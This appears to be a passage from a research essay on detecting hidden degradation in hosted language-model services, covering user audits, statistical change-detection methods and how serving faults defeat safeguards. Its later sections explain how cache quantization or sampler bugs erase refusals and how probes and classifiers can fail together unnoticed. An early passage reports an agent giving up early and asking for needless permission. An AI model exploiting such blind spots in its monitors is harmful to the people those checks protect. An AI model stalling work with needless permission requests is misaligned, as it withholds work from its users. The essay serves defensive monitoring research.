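The suspicion returned in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, described widespread speculation that the company was running out of computing capacity. Anthropic had suffered outages and tightened usage limits at peak hours, and OpenAI's revenue chief had claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity. Anthropic denied degrading its models to cope with demand. But users were partly right this time, because the company had lowered the default effort, and a model that reasons less uses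 less computing power. Cherny, of the Claude Code team, said the change was a response to complaints that Claude used too many tokens. Outsiders can't tell whether capacity also played a part.

Tibo's team found only small faults in Codex and changes in how people used it, so sceptics can fairly say the complaints were bigger than the problem. But the team missed the deleted environment variables, which a user tracked down more than two months later.

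### Audits by users

Some customers measured the decline themselves. In early April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, posted an analysis of her Claude Code logs and called the product "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Claw Times reports that it covered 6,852 sessions with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning, all from work she described as very consistent and complex.

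Claude went from reading code an average of 6.6 times before changing a file to reading it twice. Laurenzo also had a *stop hook*, a script that runs when the agent tries to finish, to catch Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission. It caught no cases before 8 March, then about ten a day until the end of the month. She linked these changes to shallower reasoning.

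In the Hacker News thread *Issue*, Cherny thanked her for the analysis but objected to part of it. Claude Code had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen since February, and he said this changed only the display. If so, logs from that period would be unreliable evidence of how much Claude had reasoned. The objection doesn't affect the counts of file reads, because the logs record the agent's actions whether or not its reasoning is displayed.

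With so many tool calls, chance can't explain a fall from 6.6 reads to two, but the cause is less certain. The rise in stop-hook cases began four days after Anthropic lowered the default effort, which makes that change a plausible cause. But the count rose from exactly zero, which could also mean that the script was new, and the audit covers one team's work with no comparison group. Laurenzo dated the change in Claude's habits from late February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later confirmed. Either her dating was slightly off or those changes don't account for everything she measured. Still, her main claim held up. Willison (2026) wrote after the postmortem that the mass of complaints "was grounded in real problems".

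A benchmark result from the same weeks deserves less trust. BridgeMind, which publishes rankings of models, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3 to 68.3 percent and from second place to tenth, according to diyhaven858.wasmer.app's *Mystery solved* (2026). Some researchers objected that the two tests had differed in scope, which is a serious flaw because adding harder tasks lowers an unchanged model's score.

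Repeating the same tasks every day avoids this problem, but the sample can still be too small. By the formula above, someone who ran 50 tasks a day and compared one month with the next could reliably detect only a fall of about four points or more. That would be enough to catch a fall as large as BridgeMind's 15 points, but not the Sonnet 4 bug, even if its effect had stayed at its worst hourly level all month.

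A user's audit of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a strange pattern rather than a lower score. The commentary *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) describes how a developer called vguptaa45 reported on Codex's issue tracker in late June 2026 that the model's reasoning often stopped after exactly 516 tokens. The developer had examined 390,195 responses from 865 sessions and found 3,363 that stopped at that number. The rate was 44 percent for GPT-5.5, 19.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and 0.34 percent for GPT-5.2. By month, it rose from 0.11 percent in February to 53.3 percent in May, then fell to 35.8 percent in June.

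The 3,363 cases are less than 1 percent of all responses, so the 44 percent must refer to a much smaller group. Even so, it is hard to see why a model would so often need exactly 516 tokens. Reasoning also tended to stop at 1,034 and 1,552 tokens, and the even spacing of 518 suggests that some software divides reasoning into fixed steps. Users guessed that the system assigned each task a reasoning budget and set it too low for hard ones. Adding "THIS IS HARD" to the prompt reportedly helped.

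Another user, nsingh2, gave the model the same hard problem ten times. Four attempts stopped at 516 tokens and were all wrong, while the other six used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and were all right. If length had nothing to do with success, the four wrong answers would be the four short attempts only once in 210 tries. A link is therefore very likely, though this is one problem from one user. The test also doesn't show whether OpenAI's software cut the reasoning off or the model had learnt to stop there. Vguptaa45 was careful not to claim proof of a hidden cut-off, but the commentary treats one as nearly established, which goes further than the data.

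By 9 July OpenAI had not published a conclusion about the cause. After later complaints about another model, Astra, Tibo announced on 12 September that the team had worked with some of the users and had confirmed and fixed several faults, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026).

### The faults that nobody published

Companies mostly explain a fault in public after an outcry. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it doesn't typically share this much technical detail about its infrastructure, but did so because of the scope and complexity of the problems. When a test catches a fault before release, outsiders normally never hear of it. The cases in this record therefore overrepresent faults that users noticed.

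Postmortems can make a company's tests look useless if they cover only the faults that the tests missed. Suppose that tests catch 95 faults out of 100, users notice four of the remaining five, and the company writes about only those four. Users would have come first in every postmortem.

A few problems that companies caught internally have become public incidentally. Anthropic patched the dropped-token fault in December 2024 but described it only nine months later, when it had to explain the top-k bug. OpenAI identified the older Codex hardware through its evals and reported this only because it was already answering complaints. There must be many more catches like these, but nobody outside the companies can count them, so the success rate of internal tests is unknown.

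The record also leaves out faults that neither tests nor users noticed, like the hundredth fault in the example. The Sonnet 4 routing bug could easily have been one of them. At first it affected too few requests to shift benchmark scores or raise complaints much above their usual level, and Anthropic might never have found it without the load-balancing change of 29 August.

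## Methods that detect a change in a running service

More sensitive measurements may detect faults too small to show up in complaints or benchmark averages. They compare the service's output with its own earlier output, the output of a trusted copy of the model, or a correct answer. How much a method costs, who can use it and which faults it misses depend largely on what it measures.

### Logprobs from a one-letter prompt

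The cheapest method looks at the model's scores instead of its text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logprobs that come with it, usually for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. Rounding noise makes these numbers vary from request to request, so the method compares averages. It collects one group of replies before a suspected change and another after it, averages each token's logprob within each group, and computes

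$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of distinct tokens across all the replies, and the two terms are token *i*'s average logprobs in the two groups. If a token is missing from a reply, the method gives it the lowest logprob in that reply, because its true value can't be higher.

Suppose ten replies from Monday and ten from Tuesday contain three tokens between them:

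| Token | Monday's average | Tuesday's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | −1.20 | −1.24 | 0.04 |
| It | −1.60 | −1.49 | 0.11 |
| I | −2.50 | −2.53 | 0.03 |

The average difference, *S*, is 0.06. A *permutation test* checks whether noise could explain it. The test randomly splits the 20 replies into two groups of ten and computes *S* again, many times. If only four of 1,000 random splits give 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.004. Noise alone would rarely produce such a difference, so the service has probably changed.

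Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models, made by fine-tuning the models (training them a little further), deleting some weights or adding random noise to the weights. They ran the test prompts in batches with other requests to produce realistic rounding noise. They also tried 100 algebra questions from the benchmark MMLU and model equality testing, an older method that compares whole texts. The *AUC* below is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

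| Method | AUC | Cost per year, sampling hourly |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Logprob tracking may not be more accurate overall than the algebra questions, because their uncertainty ranges overlap, but it is over 2,000 times cheaper. It also reliably detected smaller changes, down to 1 in 1,024 weights missing, compared with 1 in 16 for the algebra questions and half for model equality testing. The yearly costs are based on one reply per prompt per hour, so collecting two sets of ten replies to compare takes 20 hours.

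All 290 versions had altered weights, so the benchmark doesn't directly measure sensitivity to serving bugs. A coarser number format or a faulty kernel would shift the scores much as altered weights do, so the method should often detect it. But a one-letter prompt never fills an attention window and uses little of the KV cache, so the method would probably miss Gemma 3's attention bug and GLM-5's cache bugs. If the service computes its logprobs before the sampler runs, as vLLM does by default, the method can't detect a sampling fault like Anthropic's top-k bug.

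The researchers also monitored 189 live endpoints (a model as served by one provider) for more than four months. They sent requests hourly and compared each run of 24 replies with the next. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one change looked harmless, because the tokens' text changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

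Most services don't return logprobs. On OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, only 23 percent of the endpoints that responded returned them. Anthropic was not among the ten providers in the live study. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

### Comparing the text itself

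Anyone who can use a service can collect its text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. They give both services 25 fragments of Wikipedia to continue and collect about ten continuations of each from both, at temperature one. The test then counts how often two continuations of the same fragment have the same token in the same position. If *k* is the average share of matching positions, the distance between services *P* and *Q* is

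$$D=k(P,P)+k(Q,Q)-2\,k(P,Q)$$

If two answers from *P* match in 20 percent of positions, two from *Q* match in 24 percent, and one from each match in 19 percent, the distance is 0.20 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.06. For identical services, the three shares are equal on average, so the distance is zero on average. As with logprobs, randomly regrouping the answers can show how large a distance noise would produce.

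With 50-token answers, the test detected coarser number formats and watermarks about three times in four (median power 77.4 percent). In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to check 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models against the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 differed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A difference doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, though. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two services explained only about 39 percent of the variation in their accuracy gaps.

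For a closed model, the reference can be the service's earlier answers. A customer who had saved Claude's answers in July 2025 could have run this test in August. However, the test detects changes in the overall distribution, and the first misrouted requests were too few to shift it, so the test would have worked only if an unusually large share of that customer's requests had been misrouted.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results. For smaller models in a coarser format, the test's power stayed below 20 percent and was usually near 5 percent, about the false-alarm rate of a typical test. The study also found large distances between unaltered copies of the same model running on different software. Differences in models and formats may partly explain the disagreement with Gao and colleagues, but a single result from this test is not strong evidence either way.

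*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistics to the tools an agent chooses. Each answer counts only as a choice among a few tools, so its wording doesn't affect the result. This suits coding agents, whose users care more about which command the agent runs than how it describes the command.

### Prompts on the edge between two answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to make text nearly as informative as logprobs. They look for *border inputs*, prompts for which the model's two likeliest first tokens are tied or almost tied. If token A's logit is ahead of token B's by *δ*, and no other token is close, A's probability at temperature *T* is

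$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

If tokens A and B are equally likely, a tiny change in the model might raise A's logit 0.01 above B's. At a temperature of 1, this raises A's probability only from 50 to 50.25 percent, and detecting the difference would take a huge number of samples. At a temperature of 0.001, A's probability rises to 99.995 percent, and a few samples are enough. With an ordinary prompt, A is already far ahead, so a low temperature hides any small change.

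The method, called B3IT, begins by sending many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero. It keeps the prompts that give more than one answer, called border inputs. Their answers vary because batching changes the rounding. B3IT then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs. At each later check, it collects three new answers to each input and measures how far their distribution has moved from the recorded one.

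A single check is noisy. If a prompt's answers split evenly between two tokens, three new answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. A real change that made the model strongly favor one token would give the same result. Using five prompts and repeating the check reduces these false alarms.

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered open models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at about the same cost. B3IT also found at least one border input among 1,000 prompts on 73 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

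In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. According to a public changelog, one of these occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a larger one. The trial counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so it would have excluded Anthropic's Opus 4.1 fault, which lasted 56.5 hours. A shift in load or hardware can also change which token a model picks when the top candidates are nearly tied, so an alarm may have a harmless cause.

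B3IT checks the token that the sampler chose, so it may detect sampling faults that don't show up in logprobs. But it checks only the first token, at temperature zero. It would miss a fault in top-p if the engine skips top-p for greedy decoding.

### When only some requests go wrong

These tests work best when the change affects every request. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) studies services that send only a fraction of requests to a different model. Its method, IRIS, asks for random numbers or strings, because each model has its own biases when generating them. A classifier trained on known models then identifies *tells*, answers that the advertised model seldom gives.

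Suppose the advertised model gives a tell 1 percent of the time and the substitute 51 percent. If 16 percent of a service's answers are tells, the share of substituted requests is

$$\frac{0.16-0.01}{0.51-0.01}=0.30$$

For pairs of models that were distinct enough to test, IRIS detected a 30 percent substitution rate 85 percent of the time, with false alarms in 1.7 percent of cases without substitution. Under good conditions, the number of requests it needs is roughly inversely proportional to the affected share, whereas comparing success rates requires a number inversely proportional to the square of that share. If the substitute produces an identifying answer half the time and the real model never does, 750 requests give a 95 percent chance of detecting a substitution rate of 0.8 percent. Comparing success rates took 3.9 million answers per arm in the earlier example.

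That advantage depends on tells that the real model almost never produces. If the real model produces one even 1 percent of the time, 750 requests yield about seven or eight false tells, which obscure the three from the substitute. Sticky routing is also a problem because it may send all 750 requests in a session to the same server. The method may miss a faulty server that has the right weights, because that server may pick random numbers just as a healthy one does.

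An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone has swapped the model. When Zhang and colleagues compared different providers of the same model, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute these flags to differences in number formats and kernels.

### Checking tokens against a trusted copy

Someone who has the model's weights can check each token directly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this by controlling the sampler's randomness. Many engines, including vLLM, sample by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce them.

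In the example of the capital of France, the calculation might be:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4.50 | 0.20 | 4.70 |
| located | 1.79 | 1.50 | 3.29 |
| the | 1.10 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| Lyon | 0 | 3.10 | 3.10 |

A working service should return "Paris". If it returns "located" instead, the verifier records the gap between the two tokens' totals, 1.41. Harmless rounding changes the choice only when two totals nearly tie, so the gap is usually close to zero. A sampler that repeatedly drops its best token produces many large gaps, so this method is well suited to faults like Anthropic's top-k bug.

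The verifier runs the whole answer through the model in a single prefill pass, which is several times faster per token than generating the text again. In the tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when nothing was wrong. The method identified models with 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a sampling bug in which one token in 100 came at random from the model's top two choices. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, the average gap did not reveal the bug, because differences between healthy GPUs were just as large. When the researchers counted only the most extreme gaps, they detected it perfectly from 10,000 tokens. An operator who wants to catch both rare, large errors and small, constant ones should therefore monitor more than one statistic.

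A customer usually can't synchronise seeds with a provider, but at temperature zero there is no randomness to match. In November 2025 the researchers used this setting to check five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's output was close to what the published weights give in bf16, and SiliconFlow's was close to the 8-bit format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably accounts for much of the difference. This check would miss a fault that occurs only at higher temperatures.

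It also depends on how good the trusted copy is. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching from vLLM to the Transformers library produced gaps about as large as those from an 8-bit cache, although neither program was known to be faulty. If the verifier's engine has the same bug as the provider's, the tokens will match. Gemma 3's attention bug in vLLM would have passed a check that also ran on vLLM. *EKKA* also depends on a correct reference.

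A variant of DiFR compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. But the provider must record those values, and they contain no information about the sampler. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the provider, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues describe takes about half an hour per pass for a 13-billion-parameter model.

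### Canary tests and the faults they miss

A canary test repeats fixed tasks through the live service and checks the results, so it measures what users care about. *PRISM* (2026), a system for maintaining company chatbots, reruns each chatbot's full set of tests every day. When a previously passing test fails, PRISM drafts a corrected prompt for a person to review. This makes sense after a lasting change to the model, but after a temporary serving fault, the new prompt would compensate for a problem that the provider is about to fix.

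A daily test can easily miss a short fault. ChatGPT's gibberish lasted under eight hours, so a test at a random time of day would have had less than a one-in-three chance of catching it. More frequent tests cost more. DailyBench, which ran a small benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, as Chauvin and colleagues note in their logprob paper.

Faults that are rare, sticky and dependent on load are much harder to catch. Suppose eight of a service's 1,000 servers have a fault that cuts the success rate on some task from 80 to 70 percent. The fault appears only when more than 32 requests share a batch, which happens only in the daytime. Every night at 3 a.m., an engineer sends 100 test questions in one session.

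Sticky routing sends all 100 questions to a single server. The test has a 0.8 percent chance of reaching a faulty server on any given night and a 21 percent chance of reaching one at least once in a month. Even when it does reach one, the batches at night are too small to trigger the fault, so the test passes even though users on the faulty servers get worse answers all day.

If the engineer moves the test to noon, the fault is active, but she has only a 21 percent chance of encountering it in a month. If she does, she should expect 30 wrong answers on one day instead of the usual 20. A healthy service has at least one day that bad in more than a quarter of months. Starting a new session for every question spreads the test over more servers, but only about one answer in 100 comes from a faulty server.

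To find the fault, she has to test every server separately at busy times. By the earlier sample-size calculation, detecting a ten-point fall takes about 290 answers per server, or 290,000 in all. At 500 tokens each and $12 per million tokens, that costs about $1,700, which a large provider can afford. The test would flag about six of the eight faulty servers and about 50 healthy ones. Retesting the flagged servers would remove most of the false alarms.

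She would still need some tests that go through the router, to catch routing errors.

### Gradual rollouts and tagged complaints

A provider can also look for faults in its users' traffic. In a *gradual rollout*, it gives a new version to a small random group of users and compares them with users who still have the old version during the same hours. Rising expectations or a competitor's better product would affect both groups, so a difference between them is much better evidence of a fault than a rise in complaints.

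The provider should assign whole users or sessions to a group, because one person's requests tend to succeed or fail together. It also has to run the comparison long enough for delayed bugs to appear. The bug in Claude Code's handling of old reasoning began only after a session had been idle for an hour and affected later turns, so a comparison of first replies would have missed it. Some changes are hard to confine to one group. For example, a new load-balancing rule can shift traffic across the whole fleet and affect users assigned to the old version.

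Complaints are far more useful if the provider knows which machine produced the answer. OpenAI's feedback command for Codex links feedback to the hardware used and lets users mark a result as good, bad or a bug. Tibo said the team wanted enough reports to spot anomalies in any cluster or hardware configuration.

The earlier example of 100,000 users, in which faulty servers raised total complaints by only 6 percent, shows how much this can help. If the service has 1,000 servers with 100 users each, the same complaints look like this:

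| | Servers | Complaints | Complaints per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 992 | 6,020 | 6 |
| Faulty | 8 | 440 | 55 |

A server with nine times as many complaints as its neighbours is harder to dismiss than the small rise in the total. Real users report far fewer of their bad answers. If only one complaint in 50 arrives with a tag, a faulty server gets about one tagged complaint, and engineers would have to group servers by chip type, pool or software version to see the pattern. Hardware tags also wouldn't help with a fault in the harness, which affects the user whichever server handles the request.

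Reports also help engineers diagnose faults. Anthropic said that people who used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the Claude Code faults of 2026. But many agents now run unattended. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ (2026) warned that in automated pipelines, drops in quality are "silent until 3 tasks downstream".

### What outsiders can check

A customer can't run most of the tests that depend on knowing which server gave an answer. How much else is possible depends on whether the weights are public:

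| Method | Customer, closed model | Customer, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | if the service returns logprobs | if the service returns logprobs |
| Model equality testing | against earlier answers | against earlier answers or the published weights |
| Border inputs (B3IT) | if the first token is visible | if the first token is visible |
| Token check (DiFR) | no | at temperature zero |
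| Canary tests | yes | yes |
| Comparison of rollout groups | no | no |
| Complaints grouped by hardware | no | no |

Providers can use all of these, as well as internal alarms like those Z.ai and Cloudflare built. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that customers treat a hosted model like other outside software and run their own tests for each update. Unlike an ordinary software library, which stays the same until the customer installs a new version, a hosted model can change without a new name or address. Customers therefore have to keep testing even when no update has been announced.

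A cheap logprob or border-input check can run every hour and trigger a larger test of real tasks when its results change. A customer can't tell from either the check or the larger test whether the provider has a bug or made a deliberate change.

### What Anthropic promised

According to Kellogg's summary, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests in production and faster debugging tools after the three bugs of 2025. Later evidence on whether these measures helped is mixed. When users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, the company could immediately rule out its API and inference layer as the cause. Continuous production tests should make that possible, but the company didn't explain how it had done so. The Haiku 4.5 fault of November 2025 lasted about 20 hours, far less than the faults of that summer, but its cause isn't known, so it is hard to credit the new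 tests for the difference.

On the other hand, Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce any of the Claude Code problems. Tests of the inference layer would naturally miss them, because they came from the harness. In April 2026 Anthropic therefore made a new set of promises:

- more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code
- every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with tests of what each line does
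- its automated code reviewer will be able to read related repositories
- changes that could make the model less intelligent will get a gradual rollout, broader evaluations and a *soak period*, a wait in limited use before general release

The promises about prompts and code review closely match what went wrong, since each measure had already exposed one of the faults after the fact.

The promised soak period applies only to changes that engineers recognise as a risk to intelligence. They knew that lowering the reasoning effort carried this risk. But they cleared old reasoning to save time and money, and the load-balancing change of August 2025 had looked routine. Unless the company treats changes like the last two as risky too, they could still go out without the extra checks.

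## What these faults mean for safeguards

Anthropic has promised soak periods for changes that might make a model less intelligent. But a change in the serving stack can weaken a model's refusals without changing its benchmark scores.

### Why a safety result may not carry over

A typical safety test sends a model a few hundred harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. The result describes the weights running on one stack, with specific chips, number formats, batch sizes and system prompt. When the company changes the stack, the old result holds only if the change has not affected how often the model refuses.

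Such changes are common. In their study of live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues detected about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes, using a threshold that ignored small changes. Their method can't distinguish new weights from a new inference stack. They note that regulators nevertheless assess a service once, then assume it keeps serving the same model.

Some changes in the stack hardly matter. In Kadadekar's first test, batching alone changed only about 0.16 percent of results, after manual review. The risk varied between models. Among 15 models, those whose answers changed more often with batch size also tended to change their refusals more often, with a correlation of 0.91. The type of safety training made no detectable difference.

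A coarser KV cache can do far more damage. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights alone and stored only the cache in fewer bits. They then counted how many of each model's refusals turned into compliance:

| Model | Cache format | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 8-bit, three fraction bits | 7.1% |
| Qwen | 8-bit, two fraction bits | 30.3% |
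| Mistral 7B | 4-bit | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3-bit | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2-bit | 91.8% |

Both Qwen results come from formats that vLLM offers for live services. Mistral's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3 percent, so an operator monitoring it would have seen almost no change.

Xu and colleagues explain that refusal depends on a small part of the model's internal values, while perplexity averages over all of them. Suppose a 4-bit format has to cover values from 0 to 150 in 15 equal steps of 10. Values between 0 and 4 then round to zero. If those values carry the signal to refuse, rounding erases it, even though the average error is small compared with the largest values. In some models, finer scaling for each group of values restores most of the refusals. Others need a different remedy because the signal is in the large values or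 spread over many layers.

The experiment used deliberate settings, not bugs, and tested mostly small models. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, kept its refusals at the 4-bit setting. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a model's safety behaviour can change while its weights stay the same.

An alarm like Z.ai's, which monitors speculative decoding, might not have gone off either. In one test with a 4-bit cache, Qwen's refusal rate fell from 63.2 percent to zero. The large model accepted 23.5 percent of the draft model's guesses, which Xu and colleagues consider a plausible rate for a working service.

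### What happened to refusals during the incidents

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its safety evaluations, like its other tests, had not detected the degradation users reported. Either Claude's refusals were unaffected or the tests missed a decline in them.

A decline in refusals would have been easy to miss. Suppose that Claude normally refuses 99 percent of harmful test requests, and that a fault cuts this to 90 percent on the requests it affects. In a test of 1,000 requests, Claude would be expected to comply with ten without the fault. If the fault affects 0.8 percent of requests, as the Sonnet 4 routing bug did at first, the expected number rises to 10.7. If it affects 16 percent, as the bug did in its worst hour, the expected number rises to 24. A test would probably detect that increase if it ran in that hour and its requests went through the router.

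There appear to be no published figures on refusal rates or classifier accuracy during the faults at Anthropic, OpenAI or Z.ai. Both of Anthropic's postmortems discuss answer quality but give no safety results. So nobody outside the companies, and perhaps nobody inside them, knows whether these faults weakened any safeguard.

The top-k bug shows how a fault could weaken a model's refusals. Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I can't help") with a probability of 0.97, "Sorry" with 0.02 and "Sure" with 0.01. If the sampler wrongly drops "I", the probability of "Sure" rises from 1 percent to 33 percent. The model might still refuse a few words later, but Xu and colleagues cite research finding that safety training acts mainly on the first tokens of an answer.

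A faulty model may also be worse at carrying out a harmful request. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when operators compress the KV cache, models refuse less often but fail more often when they try to comply. These failures offer some protection when a fault damages the model's abilities generally, but not when it removes refusals and leaves the rest of the model working, as Mistral's did.

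### Who reports a missing refusal

Users uncovered many of the faults in Claude and Codex by complaining about worse answers. Someone who asks for help with a crime and gets it has no reason to complain. Even an innocent user whose borderline question gets an unusually frank answer will probably be pleased.

This asymmetry applies mainly to answers that only the person who wanted them can see. Security researchers are an exception, because some companies pay them to report such answers. The public quickly noticed Grok's posts of July 2025, but those appeared on X, where readers included people who had asked for nothing and some of the people the posts attacked. A private chat has no such audience. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents that year in which a modified system prompt reached Grok's users on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

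Users do report it when a safeguard wrongly flags them. Dozens complained on Codex's issue tracker after OpenAI's classifier flagged ordinary programmers and sent their requests to a weaker model.

Harmful requests are also rare, which would make missing refusals hard to notice even if everyone reported them. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and one wrong answer in 50 leads to a complaint. A fault that makes the service refuse 1 percent of harmless requests produces about 10,000 needless refusals and 200 complaints. A fault that makes it answer 10 percent of harmful requests produces 100 harmful answers and two complaints, or none if those users don't report them.

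Companies that rely on complaints to find faults will repair overly strict safeguards sooner than lax ones. If both kinds of fault arose equally often, but a strict one lasted three days and a lax one lasted 30, ten times as many lax faults as strict ones would be active on an average day.

Some faults make a model both refuse safe prompts and comply with unsafe ones, and then complaints about the refusals can help reveal the fault. With a 2-bit cache, the model Yi 9B refused 85.2 percent of safe prompts, up from 2.0 percent, and also complied with 54.9 percent of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. Users would have complained about the needless refusals, but loosening the safeguards in response would have made the unsafe compliance worse.

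### Safeguards that share a fault

Companies supplement trained refusal with classifiers, which check the conversation, and activation probes, which check the model's internal values as it runs. Probes take little extra compute because they reuse values the model has already computed.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version. A probe on the model's activations scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, built from the small model Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests as ones to refuse.

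Google has deployed probes in Gemini. In the tests that informed the deployment, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, relied on the probe when its score was very high or very low and sent only the uncertain cases, about 8 percent of the total, to a language model.

Both designs save a lot of money, but the classifier depends on the probe. If corrupted activations give a harmful request a low score, the request never reaches the classifier. The same corruption may also have stopped the model from refusing. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

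Some illustrative numbers show why this matters. If two safeguards each miss 5 percent of harmful requests and their errors are independent, together they miss 5 percent of 5 percent, or 0.25 percent. Now suppose that a share *q* of requests hits a fault that disables every safeguard. With *n* safeguards that each miss a share *p*, the total share missed is

$$q+(1-q)\,p^n$$

| Safeguards, each missing 5% | No shared fault | Shared fault on 1% of requests |
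|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |

With two safeguards, the shared fault makes misses five times as common. A third safeguard then barely helps, because the total miss rate can't fall below 1 percent. The result depends on how badly the fault damages each safeguard. If it only raises each one's miss rate from 5 to 50 percent, two safeguards miss 0.5 percent of harmful requests, twice the normal rate.

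*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about AI safety methods. If ten methods each fail 10 percent of the time, all ten would fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed at the same time. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable method can be worth more than a more reliable one if its failures are unlike those of the methods already in use.

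Safeguards can fail together even when the machines work perfectly. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested systems that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, using 560 actions that they should have blocked:

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each | Expected together if independent | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
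| Fixed text rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Two judges have trouble with some of the same cases, while text rules make different mistakes. But the rules missed more than half of the actions from areas they weren't written for.

Yang also ran into a serving problem. One judge was supposed to be Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the response field that named the model. A company that used such a judge as a safeguard and didn't log that field would not have known that it was sometimes running a different safeguard from the one it had tested.

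Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a classifier agree less closely than those of two classifiers, so combining a probe with a classifier catches more attacks. This is a good reason to combine them, but the measurement doesn't cover serving faults. Although the probe's judgement is more independent of the classifier's, its input comes from the same computation as the answer it checks.

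Whether the safeguards fail together depends on the fault. A corrupted cache can affect both the model's refusals and the probe that reads its activations. A faulty sampler can turn a refusal into compliance, but the model still computes the activations for the new text correctly, so the probe may still flag it. A classifier on another machine may flag it too, unless that machine has the same bug. If the classifier generates its verdict as a word, "harmful" or "harmless", a sampler that drops the most likely token will reverse the verdict. Anthropic's system uses the classifier's logits, which should protect it from this fault.

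Ordinary rounding poses little threat to probes. Khatri found that it changed 2.8 percent of their verdicts on generated text, but only 0.12 to 0.15 percent where the text had stayed the same. Gemma 3's overflow in fp16 could stop a probe's alarm from working, because it also made the activations "not a number". In standard computer arithmetic, "not a number" is never greater than anything, so an alarm set to go off when the score exceeds 0.9 would not go off. The danger is limited because that model could only have produced garbage, but the alarm should still treat an invalid score as a failure.

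### Safety canaries on the live service

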